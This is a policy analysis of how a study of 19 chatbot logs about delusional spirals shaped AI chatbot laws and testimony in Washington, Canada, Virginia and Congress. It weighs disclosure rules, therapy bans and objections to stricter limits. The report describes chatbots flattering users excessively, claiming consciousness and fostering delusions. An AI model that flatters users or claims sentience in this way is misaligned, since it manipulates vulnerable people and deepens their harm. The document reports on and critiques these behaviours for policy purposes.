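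The legislature passed the House version, HB 2225. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the Washington law as having tighter requirements for users suspected of being minors, so the researchers' request seems to have failed at least in part. A witness had already made the same argument for protecting adults from manipulation to the committee in January, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*.

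The clearest official record of the researchers using the logs to argue for rules comes from Canada, where Moore, Ong and Lin appeared before a Senate committee studying AI on April 15. According to the Senate's transcript, Moore said the team had analyzed thousands of pages of real chats. He said that chatbots were overly agreeable and that almost all participants had believed theirs were conscious or had extraordinary abilities, but he gave none of the study's percentages. Lin described a user who wanted to attack OpenAI because he believed it had killed his sentient chatbot, an account that matches one of the 19 logs.

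Moore asked for less sycophancy, limits on claims of sentience or emotion, and public reports on companies' tests and safety protocols. He also urged senators not to focus only on children. The written version, SPIRALS's *Canada Policy Testimony 4/15/2026* (2026), supports this by stating that everyone in the study harmed by AI companions was an adult. The study paper can't confirm that, since only four participants gave any demographic details. Even if the claim is right, an all-adult sample shows only that adults can be harmed, not that they are as vulnerable as teenagers.

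Senator Paula Simons asked how Canada could get companies to share their data. Moore replied that Parliament could compel them by law, and acknowledged that his team could not say what percentage of users experience such harm. He pointed to California's SB 53 as a step toward requiring this data, "mostly on the cases of suicidality". He probably meant SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, which requires reports to the state Office of Suicide Prevention. SB 53 regulates developers of the most advanced AI models.

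Simons also doubted that companies would ever agree to make chatbots less humanlike. Moore conceded that a chatbot that never used the word "I" would sound strange. He suggested warnings, delayed replies or an interface that showed several different answers, so that using a chatbot would feel less like texting a friend. He added that researchers were "not sure about the impacts" of such changes, a much more tentative position than the paper's recommendation.

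The most substantial official use of the paper found so far is in *AI Chatbots* (August 2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). Kira Allmann wrote it after state legislators asked the commission to study two chatbot bills. She gives the study's main figures on self-harm and violence correctly but doesn't mention how unreliable some of the labels behind them are. She also writes that the chatbots' behaviors "contributed to" the participants' experience of harm, which is a stronger claim than the researchers' correlations support, although she is careful about causation elsewhere.

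Some of the options Allmann offers legislators closely resemble what the study's authors want. By default, chatbots would be less sycophantic, would not present themselves as humanlike and could not hold romantic or sexual conversations. Users could create an account to unlock a more intimate version. The authors would go further and stop general-purpose chatbots from showing any romantic or platonic interest. The study is one of many sources Allmann cites for these options.

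Other official papers discuss the same problem without relying on the study. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on April 16, covers delusions and sycophancy at length but does not appear to cite it. Its discussion of sycophancy uses the other Stanford study from that March, which was about personal advice. The bill would require a chatbot to warn a user who expressed a credible intent to harm themselves or others. If the user did so again within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. This resembles the study's suggestion of bringing in crisis responders, but nothing indicates that the bill's sponsors took the idea from it.

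The OECD incident entry doesn't amount to policy use, since it recommends no rule.

On December 9, 2025, before the study was published, 42 state attorneys general sent a letter to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Character Technologies and other AI companies. They demanded safeguards and described "sycophantic and delusional outputs" as dark patterns, meaning designs that manipulate people into acting against their own interests. Moore and colleagues cite the letter in their introduction as one of the reasons for their research. JCOTS describes a separate letter about children's safety that 44 attorneys general sent in August 2025.

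### What the laws require

By the end of July 2026, state legislators had introduced around 100 chatbot bills that year and 16 had become law, according to JCOTS. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026) reports more than 140, but that figure covers a wider group of bills about AI and mental health.

| State | Main requirements | In force |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI; reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts | November 2025 |
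| California (SB 243) | Crisis protocol; disclosure if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human; break reminders every three hours for known minors; annual reports from July 2027 | January 2026 |
| Washington (HB 2225) | Disclosure; self-harm protocols; tighter rules for minors | Due in January 2027 |
| Oregon (SB 1546) | Disclosure; tighter rules for suspected minors | Start date not found |
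| Illinois, Nevada, Tennessee | Bans on AI systems designed for mental health treatment | Illinois and Nevada since 2025; Tennessee's start date not found |

Before Washington's bills passed, KXLY reported that they would take effect in January 2027 and be enforced under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Government Technology reported that a chatbot's operator would have to tell anyone seeking health advice that the system is not a health care provider. Reports from February differ on how often users would see a reminder that they were talking to AI. According to Citizen Portal, the version the House committee heard on February 20 called for a reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for known minors.

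The study did not prompt any of the first four laws. New York and California acted in 2025. Oregon's bill had a hearing on February 3, 2026, the date of *Written Testimony of Mandy McLean* (McLean, 2026). The regular sessions in Oregon and Washington had both ended before the preprint appeared. Only Washington's law has a known connection to the logs, through the February hearing.

The table below compares the brief's nine recommendations with these laws.

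| Recommendation | Closest match |
|---|---|
| Avoid excessive sycophancy | None found for adults |
| Deny sentience and form no relationships with users | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI; no general limit found for adults |
| Transfer people in crisis to suitable help | Crisis protocols in New York, California and Washington |
| Don't pose as a therapist | Common in state chatbot bills |
| Develop and fund clinical benchmarks | None found |
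| Appoint independent evaluators | None found |
| Separate mental health products from general chatbots | Partly met by the three therapy bans |
| Report test results and safety protocols | Partly met by California, which requires operators to publish their crisis protocols |
| Give outside auditors access to models | None found |

Legislators have adopted the recommendations that a company can satisfy with a notice or a hotline number. They have mostly left out those needed to find out whether the notices work, and broad limits on how chatbots interact with adults.

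The emphasis on children comes partly from the White House. A December 2025 executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and according to JCOTS, several states concentrated on minors because of it. The study therefore asked states to protect adults at a time when those states had a political reason to write laws about children.

Congress has not yet passed a law on chatbots. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. A Senate committee approved it unanimously on April 30. Koch (2026), in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, attributes the vote to testimony from families. The KIDS Act, which has passed the House, would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and to give minors crisis resources and break reminders. The SAFE BOTs Act would fund a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental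 health, which would fill part of the gap in evidence. It would also block state laws on the matters it covers.

### Do these laws fit the cases in the logs?

Disclosure is the most common requirement, but it is poorly suited to the problems the study describes. A notice that a chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" helps someone who thinks a person is typing. The participants generally knew they were using AI, but many believed it had become conscious, which the notice doesn't contradict. One participant told a chatbot "you're just an AI" and then promised, as a true friend, not to turn their back on it.

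The study's proposal that chatbots clearly affirm they are not sentient is better targeted. But nobody has shown that it would work on someone who is already deluded, and a person who believes OpenAI is silencing a conscious being could easily take the denial as proof of that. Mills Rodrigo calls the disclosures in these laws untested. Lin told him that Washington's law "will give us a chance to learn" whether such measures work, but said he would rather have more data from the companies.

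California's rule is also narrow, because for adults it requires a notice that the chatbot is AI only where a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Most people know that ChatGPT is AI, so an adult could use it for months without the law requiring a notice.

The therapy bans don't cover general-purpose chatbots, the source of most of the study's messages. Stanford HAI's workshop participants warned that such bans could push people from specialized tools to general ones. The bans also assume that people get into trouble while looking for therapy. Etienne Brisson of the Human Line Project told Mills Rodrigo that, of the conversations the project has collected that ended in delusion or psychosis, only about 5% started with someone looking for therapy. That figure is rough because people submit the cases themselves, but the true share would have to be about ten times higher for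 a therapy ban to reach most such cases.

Whether a companion chatbot law covers ChatGPT depends on how the law defines a companion chatbot. California's law applies to systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for uses such as customer service and video games. Washington's HB 2225 uses similar wording. The California Assembly committee's analysis treats ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots, but JCOTS reports a concern that the long list of exemptions could let mainstream companies avoid regulation.

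An industry group, the California Broadband & Video Association, thinks California's definition is too broad and prefers New York's. The study's logs are a good reason not to narrow it too far, because a law that covered only products marketed as companions would have missed every log for which the researchers could identify a model. British surveys cited by JCOTS also suggest that such a law would be too narrow. When teenagers who used AI companions named the one they preferred, 78% chose ChatGPT.

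### The case against stricter rules

Limits on affectionate chat would deprive some people of its benefits. The California analysis quotes research in which users valued companion chatbots during stress, loss or illness, often while fully aware that the chatbot wasn't a real person. Some studies have found that chatbots reduce loneliness, depression or anxiety. JCOTS cautions that these were small and lasted only days or weeks. It adds that in research on chatbots built for mental health treatment, benefits seen at two months were negligible by three months.

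The authors acknowledge that chatbots have benefits. Ong told the Canadian senators that AI helps perhaps a large portion of the people who turn to it for empathy. He worried that teenagers who carry a constantly flattering chatbot around might not learn to cope with setbacks. He favored a separate, more restricted product for children over a ban, and Moore was also wary of banning chatbots for minors.

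JCOTS's option, an intimate version that users must unlock, would preserve more of the benefits than the paper's rule. It would probably help people who start with practical work and drift into a relationship, as many in delusional spirals apparently do. It would do less for someone already attached to a particular persona. Some participants pasted special messages into new conversations to bring back "their" chatbot, and having to create an account would hardly have deterred them.

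Fiction is a harder problem because a ban on chatbots claiming to be conscious or in love would, if taken literally, stop a novelist from using a chatbot to draft a robot's monologue. Moore and colleagues answer that one of their participants began by writing fiction and came to believe that a character was real. One case shows this can happen but is a weak reason to restrict everyone who writes stories. An exception for fiction would be hard to enforce, because the researchers needed many rounds of revision to get their labeling model to distinguish role-play from sincere statements.

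In the United States, such a ban could also violate the First Amendment. JCOTS reports an unresolved debate about whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, and a related argument that users have a right to receive it. American courts generally give governments more room to require factual disclosures from businesses than to ban what businesses say, which may be another reason legislators prefer notices. JCOTS recommends regulating design features instead of content. Moore's suggestions about delayed replies and different interfaces would fit that approach, but a rule against expressing love would regulate content.

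Another objection is that the rules are too vague. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) supports the aim of protecting minors but argues that companies need objective requirements they can test. The study's accuracy check gives some idea of which rules would meet that standard. Human judges nearly always agreed with the model when it flagged a claim of sentience, so a rule against such claims could be fairly easy to apply. They usually disagreed when it flagged a chatbot for attributing grand significance to the user, so a ban on "excessive sycophancy" would probably produce many more disputes.

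Some rules that apply only to minors raise a privacy problem because companies may have to check every user's age to follow them. Pincus and several of the researchers answered that protecting all users would avoid the problem. That is a good argument for limits on manipulation, which few adults would miss, but a weaker one for limits on romance, which some adults want.

### Are 19 cases enough to justify a law?

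Because of how the researchers chose the participants, the study can't show how many people a rule would protect. The wider evidence is also limited. In an August report for the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, Greene-Sanders (2026) writes that much of what is known about interactions with chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures, and suggests that Congress could fund longer studies. According to Stanford HAI's workshop summary, regulators would need to know how often sycophancy happens, to whom and with what effect in order to write and enforce a good rule on it, but nobody can provide that information.

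The usual reply is that waiting also does harm. JCOTS points to social media, where companies kept the relevant data to themselves and legislators spent years waiting for proof. It also cites a British research report whose authors argued that documented harm to individuals has been enough in the past to force changes to other unsafe products. Ong argued similarly in Canada, saying that evidence of chatbots' effects on teenagers' development could take five or ten years to appear.

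The more harm a rule would do if it turned out to be wrong, the more evidence it should need. Requiring companies to report serious incidents and give auditors access would have little effect on ordinary users, apart from some risk to their privacy, and would produce data that the researchers lack. The 19 logs are enough to justify those requirements, but they are a much weaker basis for banning friendly or romantic language in products that hundreds of millions of people use, at least until someone has tested whether such a ban helps. JCOTS suggests that if Virginia passes a chatbot law, the commission should review the risk assessments and incident reports after one year and recommend improvements.
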